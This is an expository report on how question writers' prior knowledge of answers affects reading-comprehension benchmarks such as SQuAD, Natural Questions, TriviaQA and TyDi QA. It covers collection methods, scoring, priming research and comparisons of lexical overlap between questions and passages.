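# How knowing the answer changes the questions annotators write, and what this does to reading-comprehension benchmarks

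## What question writers see when a benchmark is built

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of questions about texts for measuring how well a computer program reads. The program receives a text and a question, and a script compares its answer with reference answers that people supplied in advance. The format comes from the classroom, where teachers set questions on a passage and mark pupils' answers. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, adopted it because answers are easy to mark and answering seems to involve a range of abilities.

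A teacher who writes comprehension questions has read the passage, but the people who write questions for large benchmarks may not have. Some see the paragraph containing the answer while they write. Others typed a question into a search engine, not knowing that a researcher would later pair it with a text. Many researchers think this difference affects how hard the questions are, and some think it affects whether a high score means anything.

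### How a script marks an answer

In many benchmarks the answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in the text. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses this design. One of its passages describes precipitation as a product of condensation that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity".

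They defined two scores, which later benchmarks borrowed. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the program's answer agrees completely with one of the reference answers, once the script has stripped out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. The script treats both answers as unordered bags of words and computes precision P, the share of the program's words that appear in the reference, and recall R, the share of the reference's words that the program produced. Then

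F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the highest F1 among them, and the benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program returns "monsoon trough". Not counting the article, the reference has four words, and the program returned two of them and no others. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is zero. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that people disagreed mostly over inessential words like these. They measured human performance on the test questions at 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1.

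Researchers use the human score to decide when a benchmark is beaten, but it is less reliable than it looks. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the remaining answers as references. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that this tests a single person and so probably underestimates human accuracy. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) used another method on the same dataset and measured human performance at 80.7% F1, compared with the 90.5% they quote from the dataset's creators.

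### Three ways of collecting questions

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 top-ranked pages of English Wikipedia and split them into paragraphs, dropping any shorter than 500 characters. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, saw one paragraph at a time. They had about four minutes to write up to five questions about it, and for each question they highlighted the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered it. The same person therefore wrote the question and marked the answer while looking at the paragraph. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Other workers later answered the development and test questions again, so that a system's answer could be scored against more than one reference answer.

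SQuAD's designers tried to discourage copying. They told workers to avoid the paragraph's words and phrases, repeated this at the start of every paragraph, encouraged hard questions and disabled copy and paste. Any wording that the questions share with their paragraphs is there despite these measures. Some of it was hard to avoid, since a question about the Rankine cycle has to name it.

For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) instead took questions from the queries that people send to Google. They kept queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short period, and used grammatical patterns to pick out the questions. A typical one is "where does the nature conservancy get its funding". They then ran each question through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. An annotator, who had no part in writing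 the question, first judged from the wording alone whether it was a good one. The annotator then opened the page and looked for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name.

These are real questions, but the filters make them an unusual sample of what people ask. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose long queries because they are more complex, and their patterns let few "how to" questions through. Their guidelines also classed a question as bad if it was ambiguous, asked for an opinion or rested on a clearly false assumption, and annotators looked for answers only to the good questions. Some of the bad questions therefore remain in the dataset with no answer marked.

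*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) collected new questions in eleven languages from people who did not know the answers. Each writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and had to ask something they wanted to know that those characters did not answer. The question could be on a different topic from the article. In the paper's example, a writer shown "Apple is a fruit..." might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Each question was then paired with the top result of a Google search for it, restricted to Wikipedia in the same language. This page could be different from the one used as the prompt, and it might not contain the answer. Annotators looked for a paragraph on the page that answered the question and the shortest satisfactory answer within that paragraph, or recorded that there was none.

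Clark and colleagues describe checking whether the questions were fluent and whether the prompt already answered them. It is much harder to check whether a paid writer was truly curious, and the procedure relies on their curiosity without checking it.

### Knowing, seeing and wanting

SQuAD and Natural Questions differ in at least three respects. The SQuAD writers knew the answer, had the text in view and had no need to ask. Natural Questions uses queries from people searching Google, who presumably wanted to find out something they did not know and had no particular text in view. If questions from the two sources differ, comparing them is not enough to show which of the three is responsible.

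In this report, a question is answer-known if its writer already knew the answer and answer-unknown if not. A passage-seen question is an answer-known question whose writer was also looking at the text that contains the answer. The writer of an answer-unknown question doesn't necessarily want to know the answer, since a paid worker may not care what it is.

The three conditions may also affect questions in different ways. Someone who has just read a sentence may reuse its words and grammar, a tendency psychologists call priming. Someone who knows the answer from memory has no sentence to reuse, but can still fill the question with details that single the answer out. Someone who wants to learn the answer may not know enough to be that precise.

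In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) distinguished the first two conditions when they listed the biases of five datasets. Two of the five, WebQuestions and CuratedTrec, are smaller collections. WebQuestions samples Google's suggested queries, and CuratedTrec draws on the logs of older search engines.

| Dataset | Writer knows the answer | Writer knows the evidence | Automatic tools help find the answer |
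| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | no | no | yes |
| WebQuestions | no | no | yes |
| CuratedTrec | no | no | yes |
| TriviaQA | yes | no | no |
| SQuAD | yes | yes | no |

The last column depends on the first, because if the writer does not know the answer, somebody else has to find it, usually with a search tool, and the dataset then leans towards answers that the tool can find. Lee and colleagues consider this a moderate bias. They are more worried about questions from writers who were not seeking information, because these often contain hints that a real enquirer would not give. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood, and mentions that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. They present the biases as properties of the datasets rather than as faults, and doubt that anyone could collect unbiased data at a practical cost.

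They say that SQuAD's question writers had to produce questions for "a given answer", but Rajpurkar and colleagues, who built SQuAD, gave the writers only a paragraph and let them choose their own answers from it. This small difference could matter, because a writer with four minutes and a free choice can pick whichever facts are easiest to ask about.

TriviaQA is the most informative row because its first two columns differ. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, where enthusiasts had written them to test other people. They looked for texts only afterwards. They searched Bing for each question, leaving out the answer to avoid biasing the results, then discarded pages from trivia sites and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also added Wikipedia articles on the people and things mentioned in the question. Finally,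 they discarded every document that did not contain the answer string. This left about 95,000 questions, with an average of six documents each. A document can contain the right string by accident, and a manual check found that the documents answered the question in 79.7% of cases for Wikipedia and 75.4% for the web.

TriviaQA's question writers knew the answer but wrote without looking at the passage that the program has to read. TriviaQA should therefore behave more like Natural Questions if the trouble with SQuAD comes from having the text in view, and more like SQuAD if it comes from knowing the answer.

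The test is a good one, but other factors could affect its result. Nobody recorded what the quiz enthusiasts were reading when they wrote their questions. Someone writing about the Battle of El Alamein may well have had an encyclopedia article to hand, possibly the same one that Joshi and colleagues later retrieved. Search engines also favour pages that share words with the query, so using search to pair questions with text can make the two look alike even if the writer never saw the text. The same applies to Natural Questions and TyDi QA, whose pages were also found by searching on the question. Quiz writers also differ from Google users in their aims as well as their knowledge, since they already have the answer and hope that somebody else will not.

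### Datasets that fall in between

Four other well-known datasets are harder to classify, partly because later papers inaccurately describe how the data was collected.

CoQA (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) consists of conversations between two crowdworkers, a questioner and an answerer. Both saw the passage, so the questions are passage-seen. When a questioner typed a word that occurs in the passage, the interface suggested a paraphrase. Reddy and colleagues concede that this cannot make the questions fully independent of the text, but they consider it an advantage that the questioner can check each answer immediately. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the CoQA questioner as someone trying to learn about a text, which is hard to reconcile with the questioner having the text on screen.

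*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) is also made of conversations, but here the questioner, or "student", could not see the text. The student saw the title of a section in a Wikipedia article and the article's opening paragraph. A "teacher" who could read the section answered by selecting spans from it. The student's first question is fully answer-unknown. Later questions are slightly less so, because each answer is a verbatim piece of the hidden section, and by the fifth question the student may have read several of its phrases. The student's curiosity was also part of the job, since the task was to learn as much as possible about the section and pay rose with the number of completed turns.

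For NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues showed question writers the headline and summary points of a CNN article, but not the article itself. They wanted questions that reflected curiosity and could not be rewordings of the article's sentences, and they rejected questions that overlapped heavily with the summary. Separate workers then looked for answers in the full article. By this account, the question writers did not know the answers, but the summary they read probably shared names and key terms with the article.

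Other researchers have classified NewsQA in three ways. Choi and colleagues list it among datasets whose askers cannot see the evidence. Joshi and colleagues mark it as not independent of the evidence, and explain in a footnote that the writers used the articles indirectly, through summaries. Clark and colleagues group it with SQuAD, CoQA and TriviaQA as datasets for verifying knowledge, and describe such questions as carefully written by someone who already knows the answer. The first two descriptions are compatible and fair, but the third does not fit the procedure Trischler and colleagues describe.

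Among the datasets that paid people to write questions, Qasper comes closest to a real enquiry. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, recruited people who work in natural language processing and regularly read its papers. The writers used a search interface to choose papers that interested them. They saw only the title and abstract, and wrote questions that these didn't answer but the rest of the paper should. In 94% of cases the writer had never seen the abstract before. The 25 writers produced 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers, and a separate group answered them from the full text. Like the summary in NewsQA, the abstract leaves out the answer but contains much of the vocabulary needed to ask the question.

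| Dataset | What the writer had in view | Knew the answer | Saw the passage | Wanted to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | the paragraph | yes | yes | no |
| CoQA | the passage | yes | yes | no |
| TriviaQA | unrecorded | yes | not shown the paired documents | no |
| NewsQA | headline and summary points | no | no, but read a summary | encouraged to be curious |
| QuAC | section title, opening paragraph, earlier answers | no | only the spans in earlier answers | told to learn about the topic |
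| Qasper | title and abstract | no | no, but read the abstract | chose papers of interest |
| TyDi QA | first 100 characters of an article | no | no | told to ask what interested them |
| Natural Questions | nothing from the researchers | presumably not | no | presumably |

The entry in the last row is "Presumably" because a query log records what people typed but not why. Some people may have half known the answer and wanted to confirm it.

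### Information-seeking and probing questions

Researchers more often sort datasets by a simpler distinction, between information-seeking and probing questions. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in their survey *QA Dataset Explosion*, call this the most fundamental distinction between question-answering datasets. An information-seeking question is an answer-unknown question that the writer asks because they want the answer. A probing question tests whether another person or a machine can answer it. Google queries are the standard example of the first kind and SQuAD of the second. Rogers and colleagues observe that someone who had the SQuAD paragraph and wanted a fact from it would look there instead of asking a system.

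The distinction between information-seeking and probing questions is useful, but it combines what writers know with why they ask. A NewsQA writer did not know the answer, which counts against calling the question a probe, but was paid to write it to help build a test. Rogers and colleagues describe some of these cases when they say that some projects "induced" crowdworkers to write information-seeking questions, with TyDi QA and Qasper among their examples. They later cite Qasper as a dataset that deliberately mixes the two types.

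They warn that the line is often blurry. One of their examples, "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?", could come from a college applicant who needs to know, but it is from SQuAD. They also give an example of the reverse. TopiOCQA, a later conversational dataset, used questions from Natural Questions as starting points for its annotators, and by then nobody involved needed the answers. The same question can therefore be information-seeking in one dataset and not in another, because the label depends on the writer's situation rather than the wording.

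Rogers and colleagues add that once researchers pair an information-seeking question with one document that probably contains the answer, the task becomes much more like a probe, citing TyDi QA as an example. They are also wary of the word "natural", because Google queries do not represent all the questions a person asks in a day. People tend not to type complicated questions because they do not expect a search engine to cope with them.

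### The claim about repeated wording

Clark and colleagues give a short version of the usual argument for answer-unknown questions. They argue that writers who do not know the answer tend to leave a question underspecified, meaning that it lacks the details needed to settle which of several answers is wanted. The answer to "What is sugar made from?" could be a chemical formula or a plant. These writers also have not seen the sentence that contains the answer, so they are not primed to repeat its words and constructions. Writers who have seen the answer do repeat them, so the question shares many words with the text that answers it, which is called high lexical overlap. A program can then find the answer by matching those words, and its score overstates how well it reads. Lee and colleagues likewise describe the overlap in SQuAD as artificially large, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that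 its writers often borrowed part of the paragraph.

As evidence, Clark and colleagues pointed in 2020 to the public rankings of systems. SQuAD and CoQA, whose writers saw the answer, were by then mostly solved, while Natural Questions and QuAC, whose writers did not, were still largely open. The pattern was real, but it supports the argument only weakly because the two groups differ in many other ways. The original SQuAD gives a program one paragraph that always contains the answer, while Natural Questions gives it a whole Wikipedia page that may not. QuAC answers average about 15 words and CoQA answers fewer than three, and people reach only 74.6% F1 on QuAC, against 88.8% on CoQA, according to Reddy and colleagues. Longer answers leave more room for two correct readers to choose different words.

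The argument also conflates knowing the answer with seeing the text that contains it. Clark and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues as showing that word matching does well on datasets whose writers "saw the answer text". But one of the two datasets in that group is TriviaQA, whose writers, as far as anyone knows, saw no such text.

The claim has three parts: writers who see the answer repeat its wording, the repetition makes the questions easier, and the easier questions produce scores that mislead about comprehension. Any one of these could be false while the others are true. Shared words may help little if the neighbouring sentences contain them too. A dataset may be easy mainly because every paragraph is sure to contain an answer. A high score on easy questions misleads only people who think it measures more than those questions test.

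## Why knowing the answer should change a question: theory and studies of human question-asking

The claim about repeated wording assumes that people who have seen an answer write different questions from people who have not. Three mechanisms could cause this difference: the passage may prime writers, writers who know the answer may work backwards from it by adding details until nothing else fits, and writers who don't know it may lack the terms and distinctions that a precise question needs. Only priming requires the writer to have read the passage, so it matters which mechanism is responsible.

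Psychologists have studied priming in much more depth than how people compose questions. The participants in the studies below were mostly students, schoolchildren and volunteers, and none was building a benchmark.

### Priming

The psychologist Kathryn Bock first produced the effect in a 1986 experiment. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* describes how speakers heard sentences and described pictures in a series of tasks disguised as a memory test. After hearing a passive sentence, they were more likely to describe a picture with another passive ("The church is being struck by lightning") than with an active sentence ("The lightning is striking the church").

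Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, combined the experiments that followed, drawing on 73 papers and more than 5,000 participants. They expressed the effect as a ratio of odds. If people use a structure with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). Write p₁ for the probability after a sentence with the same structure, and p₀ for the probability after a sentence with the alternative structure. Then

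odds ratio = (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

In a worked example, speakers use the passive 34% of the time after a passive sentence and 20% of the time after an active one, an odds ratio of about 2.1. Across the experiments, the average odds ratio was 1.67 when the two sentences shared no important word and 3.26 when they did. A structure that people would otherwise use half the time would therefore rise to 63% without a shared word and 77% with one. These figures probably overstate the change from a neutral starting point, because the comparison is with people who had just encountered the competing structure.

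The extra effect of a shared word is called the lexical boost. In one experiment, people completed sentence fragments such as "The patient showed...". They were much more likely to repeat the structure of their previous sentence if it had also used "showed" than if it had used "gave". Mahowald and colleagues found that the boost fades quickly, while the rest of the priming effect lasts longer. SQuAD writers compose questions with the paragraph on screen and usually keep at least one of its nouns or verbs, so both the boost and the longer-lasting priming should affect them.

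Other details of the experiments also fit the writer's situation fairly well. Mahowald and colleagues found no clear difference in priming between sentences that people heard and sentences that they read. Priming was slightly weaker when people completed sentences in writing than when they described pictures aloud, but every written experiment still found some. *Planning sentence production in aphasia* cites an experiment in which priming persisted even when participants did not repeat what they had heard. The effect also does not seem to depend on education. *Long-term written language experience affects grammaticality judgements and usage* reports both priming and the lexical boost in a large community sample of Dutch speakers, and literacy did not affect the size of the priming effect.

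These experiments measure repeated grammar, but the argument about benchmarks is mostly about repeated words. In priming studies, experimenters usually arrange for a word to be shared so they can see how it affects the grammar. We therefore can't infer from an odds ratio of 3.26 how often a writer will reuse the word "precipitation". Mahowald and colleagues also didn't analyse questions formed from statements, and they left out a study of indirect questions because it was not strictly about syntax. Turning a statement into a question requires some change of grammar, so the results may not fully apply to question-writing.

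It is hard to tell why the SQuAD question "What causes precipitation to fall?" echoes its passage. Someone who had not read the passage might have asked why rain comes down. Priming could explain the choice of words, but the writer could also see the paragraph and may have borrowed them from it, despite the instruction to avoid its wording. *Existential priming in L2 Chinese* warns of a similar problem in psychology, where repeated words and reuse of earlier discourse can imitate or exaggerate structural priming.

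Clark and colleagues offer priming as an explanation for the wording of questions in TyDi QA and competing datasets. They extend it to the translators of XQuAD, a multilingual version of part of SQuAD, who saw each English question together with its passage. They measured the overlap in the finished questions, which priming would be expected to produce, but they did not test the mental process. Writers who copied on purpose would produce much the same overlap.

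### Working backwards from the answer

Lee and colleagues quote this SQuAD question: "Other than the Automobile Club of Southern California ..." The answer is the California State Automobile Association. It is hard to imagine anyone needing to ask this, because a person who knew that two motoring clubs had simplified a divide, and could name one of them, would probably have learned the other's name from the same source. More likely, the writer added the opening clause because both clubs fitted the rest of the question and only one was the intended answer.

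A writer who knows the answer can make this kind of repair because they can see which rival answers to exclude. They have a reason to make it when writing a test question, which, as Clark and colleagues note, should have one unambiguous answer. Someone who knew the answer but was not writing a test would have less reason to add the details.

A writer can work backwards from the answer without seeing the passage, as the TriviaQA question about L. Frank Baum's home suggests. The mention of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* helps to identify Baum, and any quiz enthusiast could supply it from memory. But such details can also raise lexical overlap, since a text about the answer often mentions the same identifying facts. The distinctive phrase "Automobile Club of Southern California" would help a search program find the right paragraph, whatever led the writer to include it. High overlap in SQuAD is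 therefore not evidence for priming in particular.

The same question is also vague in one place, because "the divide" means very little to anyone who hasn't read the paragraph. A writer looking at the paragraph could easily miss this. A passage-seen question can therefore be very specific for a program that is given the passage but underspecified for one that has to search for it. Anyone measuring specificity has to decide which kind of program to measure it for.

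There is little direct evidence about how people construct questions from answers. In *Pedagogical Agents for Fostering Question-Asking Skills in Children* (Alaimi, Law and colleagues, 2020), 95 fifth-grade pupils at a French elementary school did a relevant task. They read a short article, chose one of the answers supplied by the software and tried to find the question it belonged to. For an article about the Nobel prizes, the answers included "Each year", which is in the article, and "6 different Nobel prizes", which is not. A question that fits the second is "How many different kinds of Nobel prizes are there?"

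This design separates knowing an answer from seeing it in the text, which comparisons of finished datasets mostly do not. Alaimi and colleagues used it for another purpose, to get children to ask more questions that go beyond the text. They found that practice with a software agent increased the number of these questions. A useful experiment would be to compare the wording of the questions that the two kinds of answer produced.

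A text may also influence what people ask about. Alaimi and colleagues cite a study in which fifth-graders read a passage and asked as many questions as they could. Of these, 93% were low-level questions, which asked for facts or simple connections between ideas. *Student Questioning* (van der Meij, 1994), which reviews research on spontaneous questions, reports that people's own reflections lead to deeper questions than a textbook or teacher does, though few studies had compared them. It cites evidence that includes work by the education researchers Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter. If this is right, passage-seen and answer-unknown questions differ partly in subject matter, which a count of shared words would not show.

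### Not knowing the answer

The person who wrote the TyDi QA question "What is sugar made from?" may not have known to distinguish between a chemical formula and a plant. Someone who had just read a paragraph about sugar cane would be more likely to ask which plant sugar comes from, because they would have learned the distinction from the paragraph.

Ignorance is only one possible explanation. The writer may have been thinking of plants and failed to notice the other reading, or may have expected the reader to guess. People often leave things out in conversation, even things they know well. We cannot tell from the wording alone which of these happened.

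A writer who doesn't know the answer can also ask a question that rests on a false assumption. Van der Meij points out that every question has presuppositions, things that must be true for it to make sense. "Does the Queen of the Netherlands have red hair?" presupposes that there is such a queen. A writer who already has a correct answer has usually confirmed the presuppositions too. Otherwise, the question may be one that no text can answer as worded, and a cooperative respondent would correct the assumption instead of answering.

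The best-known experiment on ignorance and questioning measured how many questions people ask. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, Miyake and Norman (1978) recruited 60 students with no knowledge of computers or text editors and taught half of them three commands of an editor. All the students then read a manual for a different editor, NED, and said aloud any questions or thoughts that came to mind. Half of each group read an easy manual and half read a technical one.

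| Manual | Questions from untrained students | Questions from trained students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 20.9 | 6.5 |
| Technical | 16.2 | 19.1 |

Miyake and Norman conclude that knowing too little hinders question-asking as much as knowing too much. The evidence that novices ask fewer questions is rather weak. The group averages, 16.2 and 19.1 questions, differ by little compared with the standard deviation, which was about 10 in both groups. The difference becomes clearer only after adjusting for how many questions each student had asked in an earlier task, learning a board game. Later research mostly found the opposite. Van der Meij reports that nine out of ten studies found that people with less prior knowledge ask more questions, and considers it unfortunate that the older idea is still widely cited.

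The number of questions people ask reveals little about how they word them, so one of Miyake and Norman's examples is more useful here than their averages. A student reading about the editor asked, "Is NED a person?" Someone that unsure of the subject cannot ask a precise question about one of the editor's commands or use the manual's terms for it.

In an experiment reported in *Question asking* (van der Meij, 1990), fifth-graders had to work out the meanings of words and could ask a specific question, a global one or none. When they had to produce questions themselves instead of selecting them, pupils with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. This supports the idea that people who know little about a subject find it hard to be precise. The experiment doesn't directly test the benchmark case, because the pupils differed in background knowledge, not in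 whether someone had shown them the answer.

Vague questions can also come from difficulty with language. Van der Meij's review describes fifth-graders with low verbal ability who asked things like "Does imitate have something to do with doing something", while stronger pupils asked whether "estimation" had to do with making a guess. Crowdworkers, quiz enthusiasts and people typing into Google may differ in verbal skill and effort, so differences in how specific their questions are need not come from knowing the answer.

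Knowledge of a subject also seems to affect which distinctions people ask about. In an experiment that van der Meij describes, participants could ask for whatever information they needed before making a chocolate mousse. Those who knew more about cooking asked more about how to organise the task and what the result should be. Because they were still seeking information, this suggests that questions written without knowing the answer will vary a good deal with the writer's expertise. Qasper's researchers and Natural Questions' search users both asked without knowing the answer, but that is no reason to expect their questions to be equally vague.

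Van der Meij also worked on a classroom experiment in which pupils received exercises of a kind they could already do. They had got 95% of similar problems right three days earlier. The researchers expected slightly fewer information-seeking questions than usual but recorded almost twice as many. They concluded that some of these questions only looked like requests for information. Phrasing a question as a request for information is therefore weak evidence that the writer needs the answer.

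### What the mechanisms predict

These mechanisms make different predictions depending on what the writer knew and had read. The predictions in the table are for writers who are otherwise alike and whose questions nobody has filtered.

| Writer's situation | Overlap with the answering text | Specificity | Questions without an answer in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the answer and has the passage in view | highest, from priming, copying and added details | high, if the reader also has the passage | fewest |
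| Knows the answer but has no passage in view | intermediate, from added details | high | few false assumptions, but the text supplied later may lack the answer |
| Lacks the answer but has read a summary | intermediate, from the summary's vocabulary | lower | more |
| Lacks the answer and has read nothing on the subject | lowest | lowest | most |

The general prediction is that questions written by people who know the answer will share more words with the text, be more specific and less often lack an answer. Comparing SQuAD, whose question writers saw the passage, with TriviaQA, whose writers did not, can help to tell priming from working backwards. Without the passage in view, overlap should drop sharply if it comes mainly from priming or copying, but much less if it comes mainly from details added while working backwards from the answer. Specificity should stay high in both cases.

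Of the three predictions, the one about unanswerable questions depends least on the writer's psychology, because a writer who picks a fact out of a paragraph and asks about it will almost always produce a question that the paragraph answers. Knowledge has a more interesting effect on false assumptions, which should be rarer among people who know the answer, even when they have no text in front of them.

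## Counting the differences between finished datasets

If people word a question differently when they can see the passage, the difference should show up in the finished datasets. Researchers have compared datasets by how many words the questions share with the passage, how long the questions are and which words they begin with. Most of these comparisons show a difference in the predicted direction, but its size depends heavily on the measure.

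### Ways to measure overlap

Clark and colleagues counted the tokens that each question in TyDi QA shared with a 200-character window around its answer, about the length of a long sentence. Tokens are the words and punctuation marks into which software splits a text. They ignored the 100 most frequent tokens, which are mostly words like "the" and "of". The window count, as used below, is the average number of remaining shared tokens per question.

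Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, used a proportion instead. If Q is the set of words in the question and C is the set of words in the passage, then

overlap ratio = |Q ∩ C| / |Q|.

The numerator is the number of question words that also occur in the passage. Shinoda and colleagues included very frequent words in this count because they consider even a shared "in" or "of" an important clue to the answer.

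Two short excerpts show how much the choice matters. One SQuAD question is "What team did Rivera play for in Super Bowl XX?", and its passage begins "With Rivera having been a linebacker with the Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX". This excerpt contains five of the question's ten words ("Rivera", "in", "Super", "Bowl" and "XX"). A TyDi QA question asks "What are the types of matter?", and the answer is in the sentence "Four states of matter are observable in everyday life: solid, liquid, gas, and plasma." This sentence contains three of the question's six words ("are", "of" and "matter"), so the overlap ratio is 0.5 for both questions. If the list of frequent tokens includes the function words, the window count is four for the SQuAD question and one for the TyDi QA question.

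Two other papers defined overlap in ways that change the comparison again. *Learning to Ask* (2017) excluded common words from its count of shared words but divided that count by the full length of the question. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) excluded names, determiners such as "the", and question words, then measured overlap on the remaining words.

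| Measure | SQuAD question | TyDi QA question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less common words shared | 4 | 1 |
| All shared words ÷ all question words | 5/10 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Less common shared words ÷ all question words | 4/10 = 0.40 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Shared words ÷ question words, without names, determiners and question words | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The last row reverses the order because nearly everything the SQuAD question repeats is a name. Someone who had never seen the paragraph would also have to write "Rivera" and "Super Bowl XX" to ask about them. Leaving names out is therefore better for measuring whether writers borrow wording they could have avoided. Keeping them makes more sense for measuring whether the question is easy, since names help a program find the right sentence regardless of why the writer used them.

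The overlap ratio also tends to rise with the length of the passage, because adding sentences to C can create matches but can't remove any. The figures of 0.5 apply only to these excerpts, and the full paragraphs would probably give higher ones.

### TyDi QA, MLQA and XQuAD

Clark and colleagues compared TyDi QA with two multilingual datasets whose English questions are passage-seen. XQuAD consists of 1,190 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, so its English part is simply a sample of SQuAD. MLQA has about 12,000 English questions of the same kind. For TyDi QA they used only questions with an answer, each paired with its gold passage, the passage that annotators had marked as containing the answer. These are the window counts for the languages that allow a comparison:

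| Dataset | English | Arabic | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XQuAD | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| MLQA | 0.91 | 0.61 | not reported |
| TyDi QA | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

An average of 0.38 means that at least 62% of the English questions in TyDi QA share no uncommon word with the window. The question about matter shares one, which is above that average, and the question about Rivera shares four, which is above the XQuAD average of 1.52.

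Clark and colleagues take TyDi QA's lower counts as evidence that its questions and answers have a more complex relationship. In English, XQuAD's count is four times TyDi QA's. But SQuAD's questions are longer, at about 10 words compared with 7.1 for TyDi QA's English questions, and a longer question has more words that could match. Dividing by length gives about 0.15 shared words per question word for XQuAD and 0.054 for TyDi QA, which reduces the ratio from 4 to 2.8.

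This correction is rough because the 7.1 figure covers all of TyDi QA's English questions, including those without an answer, and the 10 is for SQuAD as a whole. The correction may also remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate. If writers who know the answer add details to rule out rival answers, the extra length is part of that effect. The true ratio on this measure could reasonably be anywhere from a little under 3 to 4.

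MLQA is a bigger problem for the argument. Annotators saw the passage when they wrote the English questions in both MLQA and XQuAD, yet the two datasets' counts differ by 0.61, more than the 0.53 between MLQA and TyDi QA. Something other than seeing the passage must therefore be able to change the count by at least as much. It could be the articles, the instructions, the length of the questions or the workers, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

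The window may also exaggerate the difference. A question about an article's subject usually names it, but a sentence halfway down may call the subject "he" or "it". The window count then misses the name, although a program that reads the whole article can still find it in the title and opening lines.

TyDi QA's writers reused words from the text they had just read, much as SQuAD's writers did. Clark and colleagues checked 100 questions against the 100-character prompts shown to the writers, and every question shared one or two words with its prompt, usually a name or another word of interest. But unlike in SQuAD, the researchers then discarded the prompt and found the answer elsewhere, often in text with different wording.

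### SQuAD and Natural Questions

In *ReQA*, Ahmad, Constant and colleagues (2019) turned SQuAD and Natural Questions into search tests. For each question, they measured the percentage of its tokens that also appear in the sentence containing the answer, a comparison in which length matters less. They kept only the questions from Natural Questions that had a single short answer in a paragraph.

| | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
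| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 87,599 | 74,097 |
| Average question length (tokens) | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Average length of answer sentence (tokens) | 24.0 | 22.9 |
| Question tokens found in answer sentence | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 18.9 | 16.9 |

SQuAD has more overlap here too, but only 1.3 times as much. That is roughly three shared tokens in a typical question instead of two. Ahmad and colleagues consider the gap large and attribute it to SQuAD's writers working from the documents. But overlap varies much more among the questions within each dataset than the two averages differ from each other. The 7.4-point gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random SQuAD question would have more overlap than a random question from Natural Questions only about 61% of the time.

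Some SQuAD questions share few words with the passage, even though the annotators had seen it when they wrote them. Shinoda and colleagues quote one about the iPod: "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" The passage describes an "entertainment device" that businesses have also accepted. By their count, only 4 of the question's 14 tokens appear in the passage. The annotator seems to have followed the instruction to use different words.

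The gap is much smaller than in Clark and colleagues' comparison for two reasons. First, Ahmad and colleagues counted all tokens, including common words that turn up in almost any sentence, which makes the datasets look more alike. Second, the builders of Natural Questions found their texts with a search engine, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that this favours answers that traditional search methods, which tend to match words, can already find. Some of the overlap in Natural Questions may therefore come from the search, in which case 7.4 points underestimates how much the question writers differ.

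A Polish dataset, *PolQA* (Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk, 2022), gives an idea of how large the effect of searching can be. It contains 7,000 questions, mostly from television quiz shows and online quizzes, and the researchers used several methods to find passages that answered them. In one, annotators searched with any search engine and any keywords they liked. In another, software proposed five passages for each question and annotators only judged whether they were relevant. The software made its first selection with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. A second program then reordered the results.

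Rybak and colleagues counted lemmas, the dictionary forms of words. Passages that annotators found by searching freely contained 35.6% of the question's lemmas, compared with 51.5% for passages that the software proposed. The same people wrote the questions in both cases. This 16-point difference is about twice the gap between SQuAD and Natural Questions, although the two gaps were measured differently. The two sets of questions were also not quite identical, since annotators found a relevant passage for 6,296 questions by searching freely, while the software found one for 5,402. The software probably failed on questions that share few words with any passage.

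The effect should be weaker in Natural Questions, where a person chose the paragraph from a page the search engine had returned. TyDi QA's annotators also chose a paragraph from a page that Google had found, so its low counts are more impressive.

### Translation

A translated dataset has another source of shared wording if the translators saw each question with its passage, as XQuAD's did. A translator who has just chosen a word for "precipitation" in the passage will probably reuse it in the question, even if the language has several words for it. This preserves the match in the English original and may create new matches where the English used two different words.

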